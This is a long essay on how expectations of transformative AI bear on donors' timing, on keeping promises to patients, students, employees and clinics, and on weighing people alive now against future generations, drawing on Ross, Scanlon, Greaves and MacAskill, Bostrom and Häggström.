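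Caleb Maresca feared mass unemployment. If it happened, the owners of capital might earn more than ever, so a donor's savings would grow along with the need for them. He added that animals might still need help even if the future went well for humans.

Suppose that a donor has £1,000 and counts the good it would do now as 1. If she saves until 2040 in a world that still works much like today's, a 5% return doubles her money, but each pound does only 60% as much good because people are richer and other donors have funded the best programmes. The result is 1.2. If most people have lost their work, a 10% return multiplies her money by 3.8, and each pound does as much good as today. With the school charity's probabilities, 55% for the two familiar outcomes and 20% for mass loss of work, saving is worth

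0.55 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 3.8 = 1.42.

So she should save. More than half the value of saving comes from the outcome the biologist left out. Without that outcome, the value of saving would be 0.66, and she should give now.

Two other readers doubted that savings would be of much use. Jackson Wagner thought Maresca's future too specific to save for. Tristan Cook thought AGI would most likely lead to human disempowerment or extinction, and suspected that most good outcomes would also be too strange for private capital to matter. If there is an even chance that her savings become useless after mass job losses, the total falls to 1.04. Adding a 10% chance that she never gives the money away lowers it to 0.94, which makes giving now better. Nobody can estimate these inputs to within a factor of two, so she can't base her decision on the total, but she can use the calculation to see which of her beliefs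 she is relying on.

The benefits of some gifts also grow over time. A programme that gives very poor families livestock and training can keep raising their incomes ten years later, and if wages disappeared, those families would already own something.

Cook modelled the problem in 2022, in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*. The model divides a charity's options into fast ones, such as pain relief, which do good only in their first year, and slow ones, such as education or animal welfare laws, which keep doing good for years. In his first example, the best fast option does five times as much good as a slow one in the first year, but only a quarter as much over the long run.

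In a simplified version, the slow option's benefits fade by 5% a year and add up to 20 times the first year's benefit, which matches Cook's ratio. A yearly chance that AGI ends those benefits lowers the total. At about 16% a year, the total falls to five times the first year's benefit, the same as the fast option's. A donor who accepts the 11% implied by the Metaculus forecast should therefore still fund education first, while one who believes the chance is 25% should fund pain relief.

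Cook also assumes in his own model that each additional pound does less good than the last, so the model splits the money between the two kinds of work. When he assumed a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 instead of 2040, spending on fast options rose. He meant the model as an illustration and said it was sensitive to its inputs.

The model includes a chance that funders get a year's warning of AGI, in which case they spend everything on fast options. Wagner wrote that this "almost seems like parody", since a funder who believed AGI was near could instead try to influence what happened. He later explained that he meant giant funders, and that anyone who gives to effective health charities is doing something admirable. Cook conceded that spending everything at the last minute was a bit silly but still defended spending at a higher rate. A practical objection seems stronger, particularly for medical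 charities, because a charity that treats 1,000 patients a year cannot treat 50,000 the next, however much money it receives.

### If a great deal of AI money is coming

A donor also has to consider what other donors will do. *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively*, a 2026 post from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, says the AI boom could bring $37 billion to $100 billion a year in new philanthropy. The range comes from an essay by Nan Ransohoff. Africa Jobs Fund's *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy in Africa* quotes her arithmetic for the lower figure: $370 billion in charitable assets, of which donors spend 10% a year.

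Both numbers could be very wrong. The assets are mostly stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, whose value could fall sharply. The 10% may be too high. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* quotes Nick Allardice of the charity GiveDirectly, who says the very rich usually give about 1.2% of their assets a year. At that rate, $370 billion yields $4.4 billion. The political theorist Rob Reich makes the same point in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, but he adds that the estimate might be too low, because donors who expect abundance in 10 or 20 years have a reason to spend quickly, if they act on what they believe.

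If the money does come, it will pay for the cheapest ways of saving lives first, and later donors will have to fund more expensive ones. The large funder Coefficient Giving has already relaxed its standard from about $50 per year of healthy life to $100. A donor who saved her money through that change would need to double it to do the same amount of good, which takes 14 years at a 5% annual return.

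Competition from AI donors can probably reduce the value of late money only so far. GiveWell scores programmes as multiples of its original estimate of the good done by giving cash to very poor people, and this year it lowered its minimum score from 8 to 6. CGD reports that GiveWell now scores GiveDirectly's cash payments at 3 to 4, and puts the cost of giving cash support to everyone in extreme poverty at roughly $500 billion a year. Even $100 billion from AI donors would leave many people to give to, so a late pound given as cash would still do at least half as much good as a pound that only just meets GiveWell's standard today. Competition from AI donors is therefore a moderate reason to give early, and a weaker one than the chance that a transition makes the savings useless.

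A separate reason to act now is that charities need time to grow. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, largely because it expects more funding later and wants charities to be ready for it. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says of its grants in those fields that resources received today are worth more than those arriving in two years.

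The International Rescue Committee now treats 600,000 severely malnourished children a year. According to CGD, it could reach 10 million within five years, with the cost per child falling from $67 to $44. These figures are the charity's own estimates. If they are right, a later gift would treat about 50% more children than the same gift today, but only because earlier donors had paid for the expansion. And if the AI money never arrives, which Coefficient Giving considers quite possible, charities will have hired staff they can't keep.

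How much this choice matters depends on the cause. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Jeff Kaufman, who usually gives away half his income, considered drawing on his savings to give more now, because many Anthropic employees share his outlook and may soon fund the same things. A donor to a village library can ignore the question because no similar group of new donors is likely to appear.

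Some donors can also promise money now and pay later. CGD lists breakthroughs that philanthropists could offer to pay for only if they work, including antiviral drugs effective against many kinds of virus, for $3.5 billion. The money can stay invested in the meantime, but drug companies will act on the promise only if they trust the donor and expect the payment to still be worth having.

### Working out whether to delay

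Whether to wait depends first on what harm the delay would do, and to whom. A child who dies this year will not benefit from better tools, but a medieval charter will still be there to study in 2028. The choice also depends on what the person deciding expects to learn, and by when. Expecting things to be clearer next year is a poor reason to wait unless they can name the news that would change their mind. Finally, it matters what they could undo. A donor who waits can still give her savings away next year, but she can't take back a gift. A teacher who takes unpaid leave instead of resigning keeps the option of returning.

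Suppose that the lung biologist has £1 million for a trial of an existing medicine. The trial would help 1,500 patients, but there is a 40% chance that a treatment designed with AI will make it redundant. Spent through a charity instead, the same money would help 800 people. Results due in a year will show whether the new treatment works, and waiting for them would reduce the trial's benefit by a tenth. The expected numbers are

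start now: 0.6 × 1,500 = 900 people

wait a year: 0.6 × 1,350 + 0.4 × 800 = 1,130 people.

Waiting is better because of what the biologist would learn. If the results were not due for five years, a year's delay would teach them nothing and reduce the 900 to 810. And if they could stop the trial after a year and recover 80% of the money for the charity, starting now would be worth

0.6 × 1,500 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 800 = 1,156 people,

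slightly more than waiting. The biologist should therefore find out what it would cost to cancel the trial before deciding when to begin it.

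## Keeping promises and duties to particular people

A person can owe someone a project even after it has lost much of its expected value. For example, the choice between starting the trial and waiting changes if the biologist has already promised 50 patients a place in it. News of a rival treatment may halve the trial's expected benefit, but the patients may have turned down other trials because they trusted the biologist. If the trial were cancelled, they could have grounds for complaint that strangers with the same disease would not.

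### Why a promise counts apart from its results

W. D. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, pointed out that people who keep a promise usually do so simply because they promised, thinking more about the past than the future. Ross called keeping a promise a *prima facie duty*, meaning one that holds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. He also listed duties to return favours, make amends, avoid harming people and relieve distress. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should miss the appointment if she can prevent a serious accident by doing so. But the promise still matters, so she should feel some compunction and make it up to her friend.

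Ross imagined that keeping a promise would do 1,000 units of good for one person, while breaking it would do 1,001 units for another. He denied that the extra unit would justify breaking it, and thought that only a much greater difference could, though he gave no formula for how much greater. An AI forecast may change little in this example. A 40% chance that the transition comes before the promised benefit arrives might cut the expected good of keeping the promise from 1,000 units to 600. But if the alternative's benefit would arrive equally late, the same forecast cuts the 1,001 to about 601, and the case for breaking the promise is as weak as before.

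Ross thought it self-evident that promises create duties, while T. M. Scanlon tried to explain why they do. Scanlon's encyclopedia article *Promising* (1998) contrasts philosophers who appeal to the rules of a useful or fair social practice with those who see a broken promise as a direct wrong to the person it disappoints. He takes the second view. Roughly, if A deliberately assures B that A will do something, B wants the assurance, and both know all this, then A must do it unless B agrees otherwise or A has a special justification. This holds even if B has not acted on the assurance. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) describes Scanlon's example of a man who asks you to keep an embarrassing secret. He would have done nothing differently without your promise, but you would still wrong him by telling.

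Critics have attacked the theory from both sides. Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, thinks it creates too many obligations. He imagines Jacob, who calms his father by explaining why he won't join the army: he opposes the war, has bad shins and has fallen in love. All three reasons later disappear and Jacob prepares to enlist. Lewinsohn thinks the earlier assurance doesn't obligate Jacob to his father, because Jacob only explained his reasons and never promised not to enlist. A supervisor who tells a student that he loves his job and can't imagine leaving has given roughly the same kind of assurance, whereas saying "I will see you through to the end" would be a promise.

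Passi (2023) argues in *Promising by Normative Assurance* that the theory leaves out some obligations. In his example, an aunt promises to help Kathi prepare for the competition to become a magistrate. Kathi cannot afford to enter and doesn't want the help, but she accepts because her aunt insists. Six months later Kathi wins a scholarship, and her aunt now owes her the help. Change can make a promise more valuable, as the scholarship did for Kathi and as mass loss of work might do for a promised income, although people who expect a transition tend to assume that it will make their promises worthless.

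In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, Robert Goodin (1985) argues that our special responsibilities to family, friends and clients come from their vulnerability to our choices, not from our having volunteered. According to *Promises and Contracts*, an essay on his work, he thinks promises matter because other people build their plans on them. His view also covers people who have received no promise, such as young children. *The Vulnerability Principle* quotes him as saying that a person's special ability to help is also crucial. On this view, a charity owes more to a clinic that has no other funder than to one that has five.

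### What releases a person from a promise

A person is most clearly released from a promise when the other party agrees. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, thought that the other party ought to agree if circumstances change so much that keeping the promise would have quite different effects from those foreseen. For example, if malaria disappeared, a village should not hold a donor to a promise of bed nets. Sidgwick found it harder to decide what the person who made the promise should do if the other party refused. Some people think the promise still binds. Others think every agreement carries an unspoken condition that the important circumstances stay much the same, though Sidgwick objected that this makes the duty much less definite. Lewinsohn considers adding unforeseen and dramatic change, such as a pandemic, to Scanlon's list of special justifications for breaking a promise, which already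 includes emergencies.

The case for releasing someone from a promise is strong when the promised act has become useless to the person expecting it, but the promisor isn't the only one who gets to judge that. Sidgwick noted that people promise particular means, not the end the other party hopes to reach. For example, a donor who has promised textbooks to a school cannot withhold them after reading that textbooks do little for learning. Sidgwick allowed that nobody should hand over poison, even if the recipient firmly believes it is food, but he could find no clear line between that case and ones like the textbooks.

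A weightier duty can also justify breaking a promise without the other party's agreement, as in Ross's accident.

### Before anything has changed

A forecast may be a good reason to ask the promisee for a release, but it doesn't replace the promisee's agreement. It also doesn't usually make the promised act useless, since a clinic that will have no patients after 2035 still has patients to treat now. Even on the lenient view that promises lapse when circumstances change, the promise still binds, because only the promisor's opinion has changed so far. The pension is a partial exception. A contribution paid today is meant for a retirement decades away, so a forecast lowers its expected usefulness now.

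The conflict with a weightier duty is different, because people sometimes have to act before the danger arrives. A surgeon who promised to have dinner with a friend should leave early if flooding will cut off her hospital in two hours. So a forecast can justify breaking a promise. But the surgeon's forecast is reliable, waiting would make her too late, and leaving will help someone. A person who wants to break a promise because of AI has to show the same three things. Even if a transition is highly probable, it does not follow that waiting would be harmful or that breaking the promise would help.

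It also matters when the person formed the belief. Thomas Hobbes held that a fear can cancel an agreement only if something new has caused it, since a fear that did not stop someone from making a promise should not stop them from keeping it. He was writing about the fear that the other side would default, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) shows, but the principle seems just as sound for AI. A supervisor who expected the transition by 2031 when he promised a student five years in 2026 cannot use that expectation as an excuse in 2028. Someone who made a long promise in 2010 has a better claim to have been surprised.

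Joseph Raz's theory, which the same article describes, adds a further obstacle. He thinks a promise gives a person a reason to act and also a reason to set aside most considerations against acting. If a funder could always reconsider whether the money would do more good elsewhere, the promise would settle very little.

### Four promises

Each of the following promises can go wrong in two ways. The person may keep the promise and then see the AI transition arrive, or break it and find that the transition doesn't come.

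**The giving pledge.** Nobody has planned their life around the lung biologist's gift in 2040, and the people it would help do not know that the biologist exists, so it is unclear who could release the biologist from the pledge. Hobbes thought that someone bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself. Alida Liberman, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that some vows cannot be revoked. On Goodin's account, the pledge adds little to whatever duty the biologist already had to help the very poor. But it may have encouraged other signatories, which is some reason to keep it.

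Keeping the pledge wastes little even if the transition comes, because a donation that treats malaria in 2027 helps patients that year. If the biologist stops giving and no transition comes, the people who go without treatment are far poorer than the biologist and never accepted that risk.

The biologist wanted to keep giving, but sooner. On a salary of £40,000, 10% over twenty years comes to £80,000, and so does 20% over ten years. If the transition arrives after ten years, the faster plan will have delivered twice as much. If it doesn't, a strict reading of the pledge still requires £4,000 a year after that. The extra cost would fall on the biologist, who made the forecast, and that seems fair. A looser reading is also defensible, since the recipients presumably care how much help arrives and not which year's salary pays for it. But the biologist should choose that reading and say so at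 the start, rather than in year eleven. Jackson Wagner, replying to ScienceMon, gave a reason to keep something back. He expects a period when AI is transforming the economy, ordinary people can still influence the future, and the most important problems are clearer than they are now.

**Pension contributions.** Suppose the owner of a small firm has promised to pay £3,000 a year into each employee's pension, and stops because he expects the transition. If he is wrong, one missed payment costs a 40-year-old employee about £10,000 at 65, assuming a return of 5% a year after inflation. He saves £3,000 whether he is right or wrong, so only his employees' money is at risk.

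If he keeps paying and the transition makes pensions useless, the employees lose the chance to have spent the money earlier, and he has paid only what he agreed to pay. The pension would be useless only after catastrophe or abundance, to which the school charity's board gave 25% between them. After mass loss of work, to which it gave 20%, a pension might be an employee's only income. The owner also promised contributions, not a comfortable retirement, so Sidgwick's point about means and ends applies. Where the law allows, he could offer each employee £3,000 in cash instead and let them choose. (Whether they would be wise to take it is a question about their own saving.)

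A supervisor may turn down a doctoral applicant because he doubts that universities will last five more years, but once he accepts her, he has normally made what Ross calls an implicit promise, by deliberately leading her to count on him. If he keeps it and the AI transition comes in her fourth year, he loses some hours each month, while she loses the degree and the salary she could have earned elsewhere. If he drops her in her third year and no transition comes, he gets his time back, but she may lose two years' work. The student bears most of the loss either way, so she should decide whether to take the risk.

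The reasons for keeping the promise to her also grow stronger as she progresses through the degree. At an annual hazard rate of 11%, the chance of five years without a transition is 56% when she begins. After four years, the chance that the remaining year passes without one is 89%, and she has far more to lose. A supervisor who thought the degree was a poor bet in 2026 should therefore want her to finish it in 2030, even by his own estimates.

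A charity has promised a clinic £100,000 a year for ten years. After three years, its board concludes that there is a 10% chance of an AI transition each year. The clinic helps 100 people a year, so over the remaining seven years it can expect to help about 470 people before a transition, instead of 700. But if the payments would also stop at the transition, each person helped still costs £1,000, so the forecast has not made the clinic worse value for money.

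If the charity keeps its promise and the transition comes, its earlier payments will already have funded treatment for patients. If it breaks its promise and the transition doesn't come, nurses will lose their jobs and patients will go untreated, and the clinic may have already turned away another funder. The clinic accepted ordinary risks, such as the charity going bankrupt, but not the risk that the charity's board would change its mind about AI.

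A charity that foresees the problem can make a more limited promise next time. Lewinsohn gives the example of someone who promises to keep a secret unless their spouse asks where they have been. The charity could promise ten years of support, or support until the clinic has fewer than 20 patients a month. Any such condition should be an event that both sides can check. "Unless we come to expect the transition" would make the clinic's support depend on the board's changing beliefs, which the clinic can't check.

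### If the stakes are large enough

A consequentialist may accept that promises create trust and still think them trivial beside the survival of humanity. Suppose the clinic would save 20 lives among 700 patients over the remaining seven years. The charity's director believes that the same £700,000, spent on AI safety, would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred million. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save an expected 80 lives, four times as many as the clinic, even without counting people not yet born. Ross cannot dismiss her argument outright, because he agrees that a great enough good outweighs a promise.

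The director's estimate is an obvious weak point. She almost certainly has no evidence that favors it over one in a billion, and at that probability the money would save eight lives in expectation, so the clinic would be the better choice. But a consequentialist can fairly answer that a shaky estimate is better than none, and that ignoring it amounts to assuming the probability is zero.

The damage to trust is harder to answer, because consequentialists count it too. If charities dropped their partners whenever a forecast changed, no clinic could rely on a ten-year promise when hiring staff. People who want AI to go well also need others to believe them, for instance when rival companies agree to slow down together. However, the appeal to trust works only if somebody finds out about the broken promise. Philosophers have long challenged consequentialists with the case of two people on a desert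 island, one of whom makes a promise to the other, who then dies. Nobody would ever know if the survivor broke the promise, but many people think it would still be wrong to break it.

A secret breach would still be wrong because the director would be using the patients to act on her own forecast. If she is mistaken, they bear the loss, and they never agreed to the risk. Scanlon's general test, as Pomona College sets it out, is whether an act violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The patients could reasonably reject a principle that let anyone break a promise to them whenever the promisor calculated that the money was better used elsewhere. Each would lose roughly a 3% chance of being saved by the clinic and gain a one-in-a-hundred-million reduction in the risk of extinction.

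This reply seems to allow exceptions in the right cases. If £700,000 would cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points, the patients would be safer if the charity broke its promise, and they would have little ground for complaint. But no charity can plausibly claim that. If an engineer learns on the morning of a friend's wedding that her company is about to release a dangerous model, and she can stop the release, she should miss the wedding. She has specific evidence and no time to ask permission, and she can make it up to her friend later. The director, by contrast, has years to consult the clinic, and she can first spend the charity's uncommitted funds or her own money, though how much of her own she must give is a separate question.

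### Telling the people who rely on you

Scanlon has other principles for expectations that people create without promising. According to Pomona College, these allow a person to warn the other person or compensate them for the loss instead of doing what they expected. A promise normally has to be kept, so a warning is most useful before anyone commits. If a supervisor tells an applicant in March that he may leave for an AI company, she can choose someone else. If he first tells her in her third year, the notice is still useful, but he remains just as bound by his commitment to her.

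*Promises and Contracts* describes a legal principle that can require people to speak up even when they have made no promise. For example, someone who realises that another person is innocently mistaken about who owns a piece of property may have a duty to correct them. Goodin takes this as evidence that the other person's reliance is what matters. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who expects to stay for only two years should tell an applicant who he knows is counting on him for five.

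The supervisor has less of a duty to announce his views about AI than to tell the student his plans, because she can read the same forecasts he does but can't learn his plans unless he shares them. He should still give his opinion if she asks, or if it is shaping his advice to her, and he should give it as a probability and mention that others disagree. A respected supervisor who declares that universities will be gone by 2031 may persuade her to abandon a degree that she had a good chance of finishing. That chance is 56% at the hazard rate of 11%, and 90% at the 2% rate implied by the more cautious experts.

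Candour is more awkward for someone who would profit from it. The firm's owner may sincerely believe that pensions are pointless, but he saves money if his employees agree and give theirs up for nothing. He should tell them his view only if he also offers them something equal in value to the pension, and he should not press them to accept.

The charity can easily prevent much of the harm by being candid. If its board is even considering ending its support early, telling the clinic now gives the clinic's manager time to look for another funder. Some nurses may leave for more secure jobs once they hear, which would hurt the patients. But the nurses' livelihoods are at risk too, and they should be able to decide with the same information as the board.

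## Weighing people alive now against future generations

When the charity's director compared the clinic with AI safety, she counted only the eight billion people alive today. Her case for moving the money becomes far stronger if she also counts everyone who might live in later centuries, because the clinic's 700 patients are then an even smaller fraction of the people at stake. Philosophers were uneasy about such comparisons long before AI became a common concern.

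### Working for people who come later

In *From the Other Shore*, written around the time the revolutions of 1848 failed, the Russian socialist Alexander Herzen asked whether the people of his day should be caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a building, so that others could one day dance on the floor above. He accepted some work for the future, but he thought an endlessly distant goal was a trap and that workers should at least get a wage or some pleasure from their work.

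In 1784, Immanuel Kant found it strange that earlier generations seem to toil only for later ones, and that only the last will enjoy what the others built. He thought this was unavoidable, since people die and humanity develops its abilities slowly.

John Rawls discussed both complaints in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People who live after us can't return the help we give them, and Rawls thought this was neither just nor unjust because nobody can change it. But he thought the amount one generation has to give up for the next could be unjust. To find a fair amount, he imagined people agreeing on a rate of saving without knowing which generation they belong to. They would have reason to avoid setting it too high, since they may be among the poor who have to save that much, or too low, since they may inherit very little.

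Rawls's *just savings principle* requires each generation to maintain just institutions, pass on its knowledge and culture, and add something to the stock of buildings, machines and other capital. Poor generations should save little and richer ones more. Once a society can securely support just institutions, which Rawls thought did not take great wealth, people must still preserve what they have but no longer have to make their descendants richer.

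If AI is likely to make people in 2060 much richer, it would be even less fair to ask a poor family in 2026 to go without medicine for the benefit of those later people. However, Rawls was discussing how much to leave to later generations, and he assumed they would exist. The duty to preserve institutions presumably includes not letting AI destroy them, but his principle does not specify how much to spend on preventing that.

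### The case for strong longtermism

The best-known argument for putting the distant future first comes from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Their first claim, which is about value, is that in a wide range of decisions the best option is among the few with the best expected effects on the very distant future. They argue that the future is likely to be vast, that consequences matter equally whenever they happen, and that some present actions can improve the distant future, such as by making early extinction less likely. Greaves and MacAskill's *Summary* (2022) adds that the claim holds even if the far future is defined as starting a hundred years from now. On that definition, the lung biologist's patients in 2040 belong to the near future, along with children who catch malaria next year.

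Giacomo Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, quotes MacAskill on how large the future could be. The Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If humanity lasts that long, with as many people in each century as now, there will be a million future people for everyone alive today. If the director's £700,000 would cut the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million, counting future people raises the expected benefit from 80 lives to

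8 billion × 1 million ÷ 100 million = 80 million lives,

compared with the clinic's 20.

This estimate assumes that if humanity survives AI, it will certainly last for hundreds of millions of years. If it instead faces a 1% risk of extinction in every later century, it will last 100 centuries on average, and the estimate falls to about 8,000 lives. That is still 400 times as many as the clinic would save.

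On MacAskill's numbers, the clinic would be the better choice only if the £700,000 lowered the risk of extinction by less than one in 400 trillion, and nobody could tell so small an effect from zero. Critics call it *fanatical* to base decisions on tiny chances of enormous value. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most pressing objections. They reply that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences, and that the probabilities may not be so small. The probability of an AI catastrophe may well not be tiny, since the school charity's board put it at 15%. But one donor's effect on that probability could still be extremely small, and the director has little evidence that hers is even positive.

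### From what is best to what is required

Even if moving the money would be best, the director may have no duty to move it. Greaves and MacAskill make a separate claim about duty, that effects on the far future are the most important factor in what people ought to do. They derive it from the claim about value by arguing that very high stakes can make the best act a duty.

*In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* quotes the principle that a person ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious moral constraint forbids it, and her own interests are comparatively minor. For example, someone who could save a thousand strangers by pressing a button on her way to lunch ought to press it. The essay calls this principle extremely modest, because even moderate deontologists let high enough stakes override serious constraints.

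The director has promised the money to the clinic, and the principle doesn't require her to break that promise, because a promise is a serious constraint. This exception doesn't apply to a rich donor who has promised nothing.

In *Staking our future*, Andreas Mogensen (2019) argues that high stakes don't make the best act a duty. His argument draws on cases in which sacrificing one person for many seems wrong. In a well-known case, T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped in a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Most people think someone should rescue Jones at once, however many viewers it annoys. If they are right, a huge total of small benefits doesn't always outweigh one person's serious claim.

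Emma Curran's *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022) argues that longtermism conflicts with plausible doubts about adding up claims across many people. If we compare people one at a time, the clinic's patients have much stronger claims, since each has far more to gain from the clinic than anyone has from the director's grant to AI safety. A longtermist can reply that the football case is irrelevant because an AI catastrophe would kill people, but any one donation gives each future person only a minute chance of benefiting.

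Refusing to add up small chances has unwelcome results, though. Suppose a health service can either save one named patient for certain or vaccinate ten million people, each of whom would otherwise have a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. Vaccination would save about 100 lives. Most people would choose it, even though none of the ten million has nearly as strong a claim as the patient. A longtermist can give the same argument for adding up small chances of helping future people.

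Mogensen's other argument is about who those future people are. Philosophers disagree about whether it is good to add happy people to the world. Rhys Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, explains that Greaves and MacAskill can avoid the dispute by aiming to make future lives better instead of more numerous. But any large policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations entirely different people exist. A woman born into a miserable world in 2300 cannot complain that another policy would have been better for her, because she would never have existed under it. Derek Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*.

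Mogensen compares the choice to that of a couple who could have a happier child by waiting to conceive. Waiting might be better, but he argues that they have no duty to wait. Similarly, improving the distant future could be extremely good without being anybody's duty.

Many people would think it wrong for the couple not to wait a month if waiting would spare their child a painful illness, even though the child born later would be a different child. Mogensen's argument also doesn't apply to the eight billion people alive today, because an AI catastrophe would make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Someone who accepts his argument may still have a strong duty to help prevent such a catastrophe.

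*In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* replies that good people want to act well, not just do their duty, so they can have decisive reasons to do what is best even if nobody could demand it. This is more useful to a donor making her own choice than to someone judging that choice, because we can't accuse people of wrongdoing merely for doing no more than their duty.

### Do future people have equal rights?

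Floris also starts from duties, but he thinks future people do have rights against us. In his example, people spend money on trivial benefits for themselves instead of on limiting climate damage to those who will live in 2,000 years. A century later another generation solves the problem, so nobody in the distant future is harmed. Floris thinks the first generation still wronged those future people by ignoring them.

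He calls such people *expected persons*, meaning people who are likely enough to exist. They don't exist yet, but Floris points out that we can also respect a dead woman's wishes because they are hers, although she no longer exists. In answer to the non-identity problem, he follows Rahul Kumar, who argues that a duty to someone does not depend on exactly who that person will be. A teacher who prepares badly for next year's class wrongs her pupils even if nobody has enrolled yet. (The comparison is imperfect, because her pupils would have existed anyway and learned more.)

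However, Floris denies that expected persons have the same moral status as people alive now. He argues that an opportunity to provide schooling is valuable only because of the schooling it could lead to, so the schooling itself is more valuable. In the same way, being an expected person matters only because being a person does, so actual persons rank higher. When interests are equally weighty, those of people alive now come first. Floris would feed people who are starving now rather than limit distant climate damage if he had to choose. Future people will have equal status once they exist. Floris therefore rejects the view that the distant future matters most but accepts that it is *a* key moral priority.

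The schooling example may not support this ranking. An opportunity for schooling is worth less than schooling itself partly because people may not take it. If the schooling were certain to follow, the opportunity would seem no less valuable. The example may show only that people who might never exist should count for less, which an expected-value calculation already allows for. Floris also leaves open whether a person's status rises with the probability that they will exist. If it does, a generation that made human extinction more likely would owe less to its descendants, which seems backwards. His rule doesn't settle whether one starving person today takes priority over a thousand starving people in the future.

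### Bostrom's two calculations

Nick Bostrom has published calculations that count different people and reach nearly opposite conclusions about speed. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he counted everyone who could ever live. Every year that humanity delays settling other star systems, it loses an enormous number of lives that people could have lived there. This sounds like an argument for hurrying. But a civilisation spread across the stars might last a billion years, so a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of losing it is worth a delay of

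0.01 × 1 billion = 10 million years.

He concluded that utilitarians who count all possible lives should care much more about safety than about speed.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people alive now, none of whom would survive a delay of ten million years. About 170,000 of them die every day. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

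On average, Bostrom assumes, people have 40 years left to live. He supposes that superintelligence would bring medicine that keeps everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Average remaining life would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

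(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

*x* < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%.

At a 97% risk, people would have a 3% chance of 1,400 years, which averages 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would have without AI. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If successful AI gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching, but waiting might make the launch safer. If the chance of catastrophe is 50% and safety research cuts that chance by a twentieth every year, the first year's delay raises the chance of survival from 50% to 52.5%. About one person in forty dies during that year, so the delay is worth it. As the risk shrinks, each year's research reduces it by less, until the deaths outweigh the improvement. When the risk is low, cutting it by one percentage point is worth a delay of only about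 five months, compared with ten million years in the earlier calculation.

Bostrom then adds other considerations. The table applies his formulas to a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Launching now beats never launching at risks up to | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 97% | 8.8 years | 32% |
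| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 15.3 years | 23% |
| Life is twice as good after a successful launch | 72% | 5.7 years | 37% |
| Extra life has diminishing value | 61% | 9.1 years | 31% |

The 3% rate is pure time preference. It reduces the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33, because most of them would come very late, but reduces the ordinary 40 only to 18. Diminishing value means that ten more years are worth less to someone who would otherwise have 1,390 than to someone who would otherwise have 30. As Bostrom points out, few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling the rest of their life and dying immediately.

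An average also hides conflicts between people. With the 3% discount and no improvement in quality of life, an old man with five years left gains from launching at risks up to 87%, while a child with 70 years left gains only at risks up to 31%. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and often can't wait. He thinks *prioritarianism*, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, therefore favours an earlier launch.

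Bostrom considers the opposing view that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and would gain little from more years. This view would give more weight to the young, who lose most if a launch goes wrong, and so favour a longer delay. He rejects this view because illness, loneliness and pain are the main reasons extra years look unattractive today, and successful AI might remove them. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

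In many of his models, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. Researchers would learn more about safety during that pause because they could study the actual system.

### Who runs the risk and who benefits

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this line of argument reckless. He objects that Bostrom ignores future generations, measures people's wellbeing but mostly disregards their preferences, and never mentions consent.

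Häggström expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked how large a chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000. He expects that few would answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Bostrom considers what people want for their relatives. A grandmother might accept a delay in AI for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren might want AI sooner for her sake, and he thinks these preferences may roughly cancel out.

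But many people also want humanity to go on after everyone they know has died. Scheffler's story of an infertile world suggests that this wish can matter a great deal. Suppose a woman values humanity's survival as much as the 40 years she expects to live. Without discounting, the highest risk she would accept rather than never launch falls only from 97% to 94%, because launching could give her so many more years. With the 3% discount, it falls from 44% to 28%. Whether her wish changes the answer therefore depends partly on how much she values living for centuries.

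In reply to such criticism, Bostrom has said that voters and governments place little weight on people not yet conceived. That seems true, but a voter who would rather pay for hospitals than nuclear waste storage may still care very much whether humanity dies out.

The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A surgeon asks the patient, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be operating on everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. Launching without consent is a worse wrong than delaying without it, even if delay also leads to deaths, including those of dying patients who would gladly take the risk. Doctors who don't yet have a safe treatment wrong their patients less, if they wrong them at all, than doctors who operate without asking. A majority vote would still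 expose the minority, and children too young to vote, to a danger they had not accepted.

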